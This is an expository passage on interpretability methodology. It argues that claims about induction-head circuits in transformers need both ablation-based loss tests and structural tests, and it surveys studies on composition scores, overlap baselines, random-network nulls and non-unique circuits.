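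The weight test needs no prompts, so its result can't depend on a convenient choice of data. But it covers only the direct path from embedding to head to output. In a model with MLP layers, the vector that reaches a head may differ a lot from the token's embedding, and later layers may change what the head writes. Because of these complications, Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition of induction heads.

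Aoyama and colleagues describe a compromise called logit attribution. They take the head's output while the model processes the repeated sequence, pass it through the unembedding, and measure how much of the resulting boost goes to the correct token rather than to others in the sequence. This accounts for everything that happens before the head but still ignores effects that pass through later layers.

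### Whether one head reads another

An induction head's use of the previous-token head's record is an example of composition. In the weights, it means that the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. Let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix that compares queries with keys in the later head, and let $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ describe what the earlier head writes. A common measure of composition is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

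where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For unrelated matrices with random orientations, it is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small $d$ is 768, which gives 0.036. A much higher value means that the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys are sensitive to, but it says nothing about the content of the message.

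Olsson and colleagues use a measure that is closer to the induction claim. For every earlier head $k$, they measure its average attention to the immediately preceding token on a sample text and call this $p_k$ (the symbol is added here for clarity). They then combine the paths through all the earlier heads, weighted by $p_k$, and take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries:

$$T(h) = \text{tr}\left( \sum_k p_k \, W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h} W_{OV}^{k} W_E \right)$$

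The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly head $h$ attends from a current token $s$ to a position that follows $t$. On the diagonal, $s$ and $t$ are the same token, so a large positive trace means the head attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. In small models, the trace correlates well with the prefix-matching score.

The trace has no natural scale, so it is easiest to interpret by comparing heads within one model. It also tests for only one induction mechanism. A head that finds the right position through a second mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, could have a low trace and still be an induction head. A low trace is therefore evidence against the circuit as described, but not against induction in general.

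Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the explanation more directly in a comment published with the same paper. In two-layer attention-only models, Redwood replaced a head's attention pattern with the one the explanation predicts and left the rest of the model running. If $L$ is the normal loss, $L_{-h}$ the loss without the head and $L_{\text{ideal}}$ the loss with the idealised pattern, then the share of the head's contribution that the explanation recovers is

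$$\frac{L_{-h} - L_{\text{ideal}}}{L_{-h} - L}$$

For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to the first token in the text and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The basic account of an induction head left about a third of its contribution unexplained, even in these simple models. The percentage recovered depends on both the loss and the predicted structure, so it is a good supplement to the separate tests.

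### Sparsity in a predicted basis

Some explanations predict a pattern in the weights that is visible only after a change of coordinates. The classic example is a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it does so with trigonometry. The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ at a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. It combines two numbers using identities such as

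$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit built from terms of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which are largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

If this is right, a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix over the 113 numbers should leave most of its weight at a few frequencies. Let $v_1 \le \dots \le v_n$ be the sizes of the Fourier components in increasing order. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, summarises how concentrated they are:

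$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j - n - 1)\, v_j}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j}$$

The coefficient is zero if all the components are equal and close to 1 if a single component dominates. Nanda and colleagues tracked it during training. They also measured the loss after removing the key frequencies, and again after removing everything else. Their study is therefore an early example of using loss and structural measures together, though it set no passing thresholds.

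A fair random baseline for this measure has to include a search for the strongest frequencies, because the researchers identified the network's five key frequencies by examining it after training. Five frequencies chosen in advance occupy 10 of the 113 Fourier directions, so they would hold about 9% of a random embedding's squared size. The five strongest of the 56 available frequencies would hold more than that. The Gini coefficient avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing frequencies.

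Shuffling which number goes with which embedding vector is a suitable null because it destroys the Fourier pattern. Randomly rotating the residual stream would not work, since it changes every entry in the embedding matrix but preserves the size of each Fourier component. The real and rotated networks would therefore always score the same.

A sparse embedding shows that the network has the right waves available, but not that later layers multiply them as the identity requires. The same prediction also has to hold later in the network, for instance in the weights from the MLP layer to the logits.

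### Edges of an extracted graph

Automated methods produce a circuit as a list of edges, and it is tempting to treat the list itself as the structure. A researcher might then say that two circuits share a mechanism if their lists overlap enough. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either list:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

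*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether a difference between lists implies a difference in mechanism. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, much like the running example, and only the words' frequency in the model's training data varied. The study used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three fresh datasets for each. It then produced 75 circuits by running an automated pruning method on five Pythia models (open language models with public training data) of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

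In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. These results suggested that the circuits were specialised, but the differences in overlap were tiny. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two random edge sets of that size would score about 0.014, so the circuits had a lot in common. However, a score of 0.385 means that even two circuits for the same band shared only a little over half their edges.

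The researchers next tested whether edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The average improvement on the other bands was 81% of the improvement on the band's own words in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. Internal activations also proved interchangeable when the researchers swapped them between bands.

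Keeping only the edges that every extraction agrees on can discard edges that the behaviour needs. Edges present in all five conditions recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

To check the study's pipeline, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that demonstrably relied on different components, and the pipeline detected both the structural and the functional difference. It could still miss small effects in the main experiment. It had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component. Within those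 limits, different edge lists were not evidence of different mechanisms, so a gate that required circuits to match a reference list could reject a correct claim.

Overlap can also be misleadingly high. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares two models that predict the next step of simple logical proofs, an ordinary model and one whose training held 75% of the weights at zero. It ranks each model's attention heads by how many circuit connections pass through them and keeps the top ten out of 1,024.

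| Comparison | Examples both models solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random baseline for groups of connections | 0.155 | 0.137 |

A Jaccard index of 0.666 for two lists of ten heads means that they share eight, but this was weak evidence of a shared circuit because most of the overlap came from how the code broke ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the code chose among them in a fixed order, so it tended to fill both lists with the same heads. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the models, graphs or scores, the overlap fell to about one shared head in every two comparisons.

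Two other comparisons gave little sign of a shared circuit. Overlap between groups of connections was close to its random baseline ($p = 0.32$ and $0.39$), though this doesn't prove that nothing is shared. A separate method, which scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off, gave a head overlap of 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random choice.

Even an overlap score near 0.8 may be barely above chance. When the researchers extracted the circuit twice from the same model, groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the 75%-sparse model, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score should therefore be reported with its tie-breaking rule and a random baseline that uses the same list sizes and candidate pool.

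### What to compare the score with

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) did a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could predict the review's sentiment to some extent.

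Correcting for the number of correlations tested would deal with the first result. Méloux and colleagues are more worried about effects far above chance but no larger than those from a random network. Even random weights pass on information about which words are in the input, so a classifier can find sentiment that the network never computed. The remedy is to run the whole analysis on a randomised network and use its score as the null.

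This null is more demanding for some measurements than for others. It can be a serious test for a classifier or an automated circuit search, since either can find something in almost any network. It is a weak test for prefix matching, because a newly initialised transformer typically spreads its attention almost evenly and would score near 0.014. Nearly any head that has learned to attend selectively to earlier tokens could beat that. Méloux and colleagues themselves call ruling out such artefacts a low bar, and suggest other nulls, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model.

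For induction, a model that has learned a good deal about language but has no induction heads makes a better null than a network that has learned nothing. A partly trained model can meet this condition if the checkpoint is early enough, since Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly and early in training. They also trained small models on texts of 16 tokens or fewer, and these never developed induction heads. Suitable checkpoints are hard to find for larger models, and Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only available model family with early enough ones.

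The running example compares $S$ with other heads in the same layers, which tests whether the heads in $S$ stand out within this trained model. Matching by layer matters because depth alone affects the score, so a random head from the wrong depth would be too easy to beat. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of their 24- and 40-layer models.

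The drawback is that a layer contains few heads. Suppose $S$ is a single head in GPT-2 small. Its layer has 12 heads, so a random draw picks $S$ one time in 12, and the p-value can't be expected to fall much below 0.083 however many draws the researcher makes. Excluding $S$ from the draws would produce a tiny p-value, but only by counting the same 11 heads repeatedly. If $S$ instead has one head in each of two layers, there are 144 possible sets, which is enough to reach 0.05.

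Other induction heads in the same layer also make the test harder to pass. That is fair if the claim is that $S$ contains the model's main induction heads. If the claim is only that the heads in $S$ are induction heads, a fixed minimum score would be more suitable than a ranking.

A researcher making a claim about what training tends to produce should compare models trained from different random seeds. The comparison should not depend on arbitrary labels such as head numbers. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. Raw weights are no easier to match across models. The researcher can directly compare the number of heads above a given prefix-matching score, or the Gini coefficient of an embedding. In the addition example, the claim should be that the network uses a few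 frequencies, since a network trained from another seed may use different ones.

### Choosing a criterion that can reject a claim

A structural criterion should follow from the claimed mechanism. If heads look up an earlier occurrence and copy what followed, they must attend to the right position and raise the right logit. If they find the position with the help of a previous-token head, the composition measure should also be high. Without the composition test, a researcher can still claim that the heads match and copy, but not that they rely on a previous-token head. The induction claim doesn't imply overlap with a published list of edges, since many sets of edges could implement the same mechanism. Using that overlap as the criterion would measure something other than what the claim is about. Méloux and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch as a failure in its own right, and more data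 can't fix it.

The criterion must also be able to reject components, and a researcher can check this in advance on components that should fail. Huang's three layer-0 heads are a good test because the composition trace isn't defined in that layer. A criterion that accepted them as standard induction heads would be too lenient to use.

Finally, the researcher should not have selected the components using the same measurement that tests their structure. Selecting them with a related measurement solves only part of the problem. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores are more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the range, so heads chosen for one are more likely to pass a test for the other. In the running example, it would be cleaner to choose $S$ by its ablation effects on one set of texts, use separate texts for the loss criterion,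 and then require every head in $S$ to show both prefix matching and copying.

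## Why passing one criterion does not imply passing the other

The case for a joint gate rests on four premises:

1. A claim such as "these heads form an induction circuit" asserts that the heads matter to the behaviour and that they produce it by a particular mechanism.
2. Loss tests show whether the heads matter but usually leave the mechanism open.
3. Structural tests bear on the mechanism but don't show that the model relies on it.
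4. In real models, components can pass either test and fail the other.

If all four are true, anyone making the full claim needs both tests. Whether components do pass one test and fail the other is an empirical question. The structural test would be redundant if every set of heads that passed the loss test also had the claimed structure, and ablation would be unnecessary if every set with that structure also passed the loss test.

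Loss tests give some evidence about mechanism when the inputs are well chosen. A model has few ways to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens other than looking up the earlier copy, so heads that affect the loss much more there than elsewhere probably take part in the lookup. But they could be induction heads, previous-token heads, or heads that do other preparatory work.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. A structural test that records an attention pattern in an intact model gives evidence only of association. Even a sharp pattern doesn't show what would happen if the head were removed.

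### Heads that are active together

Xu studied whether heads that tend to be active together form a circuit, using an ablation test that Xu calls "closure". The study covers three language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, meaning they use all their weights on every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 8 of the 64 small feed-forward networks in each layer.

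For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any single position. A head counts as on ($s_i = +1$) when this share is above the head's own median, and as off ($s_i = -1$) otherwise. A statistical model then predicts each head's state from the states of the others:

$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $h_i$ is head $i$'s general tendency to be on, and $J_{ij}$ measures how closely heads $i$ and $j$ are linked after allowing for all the other heads. Xu grouped heads with strong links and chose one group per test as the candidate circuit. Xu measured the links without using what the heads attend to, but preferred candidates whose heads shared a known attention pattern.

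Xu then zeroed the candidate's heads, did the same to five random sets of equal size, and computed

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{candidate}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

for loss, accuracy and target logit. To pass, the ablation must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the target logit. At least one z-score must be larger than about 1.8 in size, and no more than one of the five random sets may raise the loss as much as the candidate does.

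| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss (nats) | Average change for random sets | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, target logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated pairs | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, repeated pairs | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | +2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | Pass |
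| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 | Fail |

The z-scores exaggerate the differences between the passes. OLMo's score of 36.4 on natural text comes from a smaller rise in loss than its score of 1.8 on repeated pairs. The five random sets happened to have nearly identical effects on natural text, and five sets are too few to estimate the spread well.

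Pythia's score of −52.5 for the target logit is even harder to take at face value. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats, so the competing logits must have fallen almost as far. A shared shift like this makes the target logit misleading. Xu instead concludes that later layers partly rebuild what the ablation removed, and recommends the target logit as the main measure. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

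Heads can pass a loss test without having the relevant structure, as OLMo's did on repeated pairs. Each text in that test contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, and later ends with another A, so the right continuation is B. The candidate circuit consisted of five heads in layer 0 that attend mainly to the current token, and none of them can be an induction head. Zeroing them still did about three times as much damage as zeroing random heads in the same layer.

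The model was hardly doing induction. It got 1% of the texts right, and its loss of 9.47 nats was worse than the 9.20 it would have got by guessing uniformly among the 9,900 tokens that Xu drew from. The ablation probably damaged something more general. Xu calls the five heads a circuit because the model needs them, but doesn't call them an induction circuit. Someone who relied only on the task's name and the ablation might well call them that, and a structural test would catch the mistake.

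### The group whose removal helped

On natural text, Xu's method at first found almost nothing in OLMoE. The groups it produced were unrelated to the heads' known attention patterns. Xu suspected that routing was hiding the structure, so he split the texts into four sets by which experts they activated and repeated the analysis within each set.

In one set of 637 texts, the groups now agreed with the known patterns about as well as in the dense models. They scored 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu compared this with ten random splits of the same texts, which averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the structure was real by the usual statistical standards.

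Zeroing the chosen 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the 637 texts and by 1.25 nats on the rest, while zeroing random sets of heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. A model can't depend on heads for a prediction that improves without them, so the candidate failed. Xu says that none of the three measures showed the predicted damage on the 637 texts, but accuracy and the target logit both fell slightly, which counts as damage under the study's own rule. The loss result was enough to fail the candidate because the rule requires all three measures to move in the predicted direction.

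This is good evidence that a statistically solid grouping need not be a circuit. It is weaker evidence about structural tests, because only 2 of the 22 heads had a recognised attention pattern, so the group would probably have failed a structural test as well. The text may also be unusual, since removing random heads lowered the loss on it in all three models. Xu also used only zero ablation, which can behave oddly.

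### Checkpoints where pattern and effect separate

Xu's two checkpoint cases are more directly relevant to the argument. Xu took heads that have a known attention pattern in the finished model, then measured both the pattern and the effect of ablating the heads in a copy saved earlier in training. Xu measured the pattern by selectivity, which is a head's attention to its usual target divided by the attention the target would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu normally labels a head only when this ratio reaches 30.

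The heads in OLMo 1B that end up attending to the first token of a text had a selectivity of 0.6 after 2 billion training tokens, so they attended to that token less than they would by chance. Ablating them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random sets of heads did. The loss barely changed ($z = +0.4$), so this example is weak. Pythia 1B is a better example. After 6 billion tokens, its first-token heads had a selectivity of 8.7, still far below the threshold, and ablating them clearly worsened both loss ($z = +3.5$) and accuracy ($z = -8.0$).

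Xu calls this "function without form". The heads could also have had a different function, since Xu chose them for what they would do later, and an ablation can't show what they were doing then. Calling them first-token heads at that checkpoint would have been wrong even though the model depended on them.

The reverse case comes from Pythia 1B after 1 billion tokens. Its previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but removing them did no harm. The loss was 5.4 standard deviations better than when random sets of heads were removed, and accuracy was roughly unchanged. A selectivity of 74 is below the 100 that Xu had required in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* for membership of a previous-token circuit. Xu nevertheless considers the pattern well past any threshold for declaring a circuit, and few people looking at the attention pattern would doubt what it was. Xu leaves the cause open,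 but later heads may not yet have learned to use what these heads write.

### Stronger patterns and greater reliance

A fully trained model can also have heads with clear patterns whose removal barely hurts its performance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts the second copy of a random block than the first. In each of several models, the researchers set the outputs of the five heads with the strongest induction patterns to their mean values, which removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement, depending on the model. Redundancy could explain much of the difference between models, but the strength of the pattern alone wouldn't have predicted it.

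This may not contradict Xu's finding that three to six heads are necessary for induction in every model. Xu's test texts repeat only a single pair, and the three largest models got between 1% and 5% of them right. A few heads may well account for an ability that weak, while many more contribute when a whole block repeats.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen the pattern through training. Among the ordinary training texts, they placed snippets made of 20 random tokens followed by a copy of those tokens. The chance of a snippet before any given text fell steadily from 50% at the start to zero by the end. Other models saw snippets with the copy reversed, or a mixture of the two kinds, and a baseline group trained on natural text only. All models of a given size (0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters) had the same number of updates on the same number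 of tokens, so extra computation can't explain any difference between them. With the token count fixed, the snippets replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them two or three layers earlier, but the models were no better at learning from examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters the effect on the heads reversed. The baseline had 12 heads with a positive induction score, against 6 in the best snippet-trained model, and it also did better on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word. The claim in the paper's abstract that the snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore doesn't hold at the largest size.

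Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and compared the change in the score on those tasks with the change after removing the same number of random heads:

| Model size | Natural text only, induction heads removed | Natural text only, random heads removed | With forward copies, induction heads removed | With forward copies, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
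| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained only on natural text rely more on their induction heads. For the smallest models the gap is large, although a 17% improvement from removing random heads suggests a lot of noise. For the middle size, the conclusion holds only if one ignores the controls, because relative to random removal, the model trained on forward copies lost more (14.1 points) than the baseline (10.4).

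The ablated sets also match their description poorly. With 12 to 24 heads per layer, the top 2% must mean one head from every layer, even if the layer has no induction head. In the smallest baseline model, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive score.

Making induction heads appear earlier and in slightly greater numbers didn't make the smaller models better learners. In every comparison, though, removing the heads with high structural scores hurt performance more than removing random ones. The two criteria are therefore related, since the structural score helps identify which heads matter within a model.

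How much a pattern matters can also vary between models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied the task of naming the indirect object ("Mary") in the same three models as the closure study. Removing the previous-token heads cut Pythia 1B's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26.

Pythia also has late heads that attend to the right name much more than to the wrong one, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. Removing the five clearest examples raised accuracy by 7 points. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average (standard deviation 4.0), so the improvement may be chance. Either way, there is no sign that the model's accuracy depends on these heads.

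Xu then removed the name-mover-like heads together with five heads that attend to the wrong name. Removing the wrong-name heads alone had caused a 33-point drop. Removing both groups caused a 53-point drop, and the model then scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. The name-mover-like heads therefore contribute when the wrong-name heads are missing, which is another case of redundancy hiding a head's role.

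### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads appear at about the same time as a sudden improvement in a model's use of context. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that they underlie in-context learning in general, including tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested part of this idea by changing what the model is trained on. In their method, Hapax, the training loss skips every token that an induction head could have predicted. The skipped positions are

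$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \text{for some } i < j,\ (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. If "D" and "urs" have already appeared together, the next "urs" after a "D" doesn't count. The model still reads these tokens, but gets no reward for predicting them.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which skipped 31.7% of the positions. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the normal model's. Fewer training signals can't explain the drop, because a control model that skipped the same number of positions at random scored 93.5% on this test after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

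Hapax averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal model 20.6% on 34 tasks that need a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other country-capital pairs. Some of the normal model's success came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. When the researchers excluded such cases, Hapax scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

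This kind of in-context learning can develop with much less copying and without a sudden increase in induction heads. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary trained model uses its induction heads for such tasks; testing that would require ablations in the ordinary model. The main comparison uses one random seed, although two more seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

Researchers had supported the link between induction heads and in-context learning by measuring the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In the normal model, this difference jumps when induction heads form. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only tokens that copying can't predict, the jump disappeared. A loss test can pass for the wrong reason if a different skill from the one in the claim improves predictions on most of its examples.

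Some heads in the Hapax model also had a prefix-matching attention pattern but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. This was true of six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Only one Hapax head scored above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the normal model.

Part of the pattern may arise without training the heads. The researchers took a layer's output, which carried previous-token information, from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it suggests that random weights can give some heads a tendency towards induction before induction improves the model's predictions.

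### Many circuits for one behaviour

A perfect loss score can leave the circuit undetermined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

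They then looked for a logic gate that each neuron in a circuit could be computing. XOR can be built as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", so circuits that compute it can contain different gates. The neurons' activations often don't settle which gates are present. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. It computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

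As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found this way rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

These results count against relying on sufficiency alone, but they are also a problem for requiring both tests. Asking for an interpretation that fits the activations is a kind of structural test, and hundreds of interpretations passed it. Two tests will usually exclude more candidates than one, but they may still leave several. If a circuit passes both, a researcher can say that the evidence fits the claimed mechanism, but would need to test rival mechanisms before saying that it is the only one.

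The study used tiny networks and did not require circuits to be necessary, a requirement that would presumably have eliminated some of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports alternative circuits in real language models. They were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Circuits that are easy to read but wrong

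A circuit small enough to read may still have these problems. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them to obtain small circuits for narrow tasks. A replication, published as a blog post, confirmed that these models usually give smaller circuits than ordinary models do and that the circuits look interpretable. It then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

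One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and about ten nodes were enough to do it. The replication then changed the correct answers to arbitrary words, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of the answers right. Pruning can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

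The circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly and relied on nodes active only on names to pick out the information. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

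The differences also affected predictions. In a simplified version of the indirect-object task, the circuit had to predict the pronoun for the first of two people. Every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 81%.

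This evidence comes from one informal study of small models, and it concerns the pruning method more than sparse training itself. But it shows that a circuit can pass a sufficiency test and have a clear structure, and still misdescribe the model. The structural criterion should therefore be applied to the components inside the intact model, as in the running example, because pruning may have created the structure found in a pruned circuit. One proposed way to make the loss test stricter is to remove random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other components, instead of always removing all of them, so that a circuit can't pass because of one lucky combination of deletions.

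### If intervention alone should decide

Some researchers accept much of this evidence and conclude that structural tests should only suggest candidates. The closure study takes this view in its subtitle, "Co-activation Proposes, Ablation Disposes". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also treats head ablation as the strongest available way to establish causal relationships in a network. It adds that a head's observed attention pattern can matter causally even if other patterns would have produced the same output.

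There is a good argument for this position. Researchers devise structural measures for mechanisms they already know, so requiring a structural test could lead them to reject a real circuit that works in an unfamiliar way. And if a structural feature makes no difference to the output under any intervention, it is hard to see why an explanation of the output should include it. Interventions can also test mechanisms directly. For example, if heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, changing the copied token should change what they promote. With enough such interventions, a separate structural test would add little.

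*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) gives an example in GPT-2. Let $M$ be the matrix that turns two token vectors into an attention score. It splits into two parts:

$$M_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top), \qquad M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

The antisymmetric part $M_A$ makes the score for token $x$ attending to token $y$ differ from the score for $y$ attending to $x$. Deleting only $M_A$ from head 1 in layer 5, a known induction head, raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. The same deletion in two other known induction heads raised it by about 0.03. None of the summary statistics the researchers computed from the weights predicted which heads would be affected (correlations were about 0.1 or less).

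Heads could pass both tests by having the claimed attention pattern but being necessary for an unrelated reason. Intervening on the pattern itself, as Redwood did in its experiment with idealised attention, tests whether the pattern is why the heads are necessary. Where researchers can run this intervention, it is better evidence for the mechanism than passing the two tests separately.

In practice, though, "intervention decides" often means a single ablation of the whole set, which can't establish as much. Even which components matter may depend on the ablation method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. Huang describes a head-ablation result, positive or null, as "not self-certifying". Xu's earlier recipe is also more balanced than the closure study's subtitle. Xu describes each step,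 including ablation, as unsound on its own, and relies on the attention screen to make a finding specific to a task.

A well-controlled ablation supports the claim that the model depends on the ablated heads for the task, given the replacement and inputs used. That may be enough for someone deciding which heads to monitor or edit. But the ablation doesn't support a description of how the heads work unless the interventions distinguish that description from competing ones.

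### If any faithful subgraph is a circuit

Whether a circuit claim asserts a mechanism is open to dispute. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as implementing a task if the pruned model performs almost as well as the full one, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and states that the result depends on the method. Under these definitions, a circuit claim includes no mechanism for a structural test to check.

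This position is coherent and has some advantages. The definition is explicit, a computer can check it, and it works for behaviours that nobody has a theory of. It also makes non-uniqueness much less troubling, because two different subgraphs can both be sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that search algorithms sample from a family of interchangeable subgraphs, and that a researcher should repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs. Méloux and colleagues allow that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the model.

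Interchangeability still has to be tested in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers must also test the subgraph they report. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search had rejected. Keeping them all raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges, so the high score came from a much larger circuit than the one reported.

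A circuit that is faithful on average over a set of prompts can still fail on a subset. For example, a circuit that loses only 1% of accuracy on 1,000 prompts could fail all ten prompts of one particular kind. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* states that a circuit faithful on a whole set is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset, which is true if the tolerance applies to every prompt rather than to the average. Failures can be much worse on prompts outside the set, as the pronoun circuits show.

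A faithful subgraph shows that its components and connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs. Since several subgraphs may qualify, this doesn't show that it is "the circuit", or that the intact model produces its answer this way. A researcher who only needs to claim sufficiency can reasonably skip the structural test. But a researcher who calls the same subgraph an induction circuit is also claiming that it works by matching and copying, and its performance alone can't support that.

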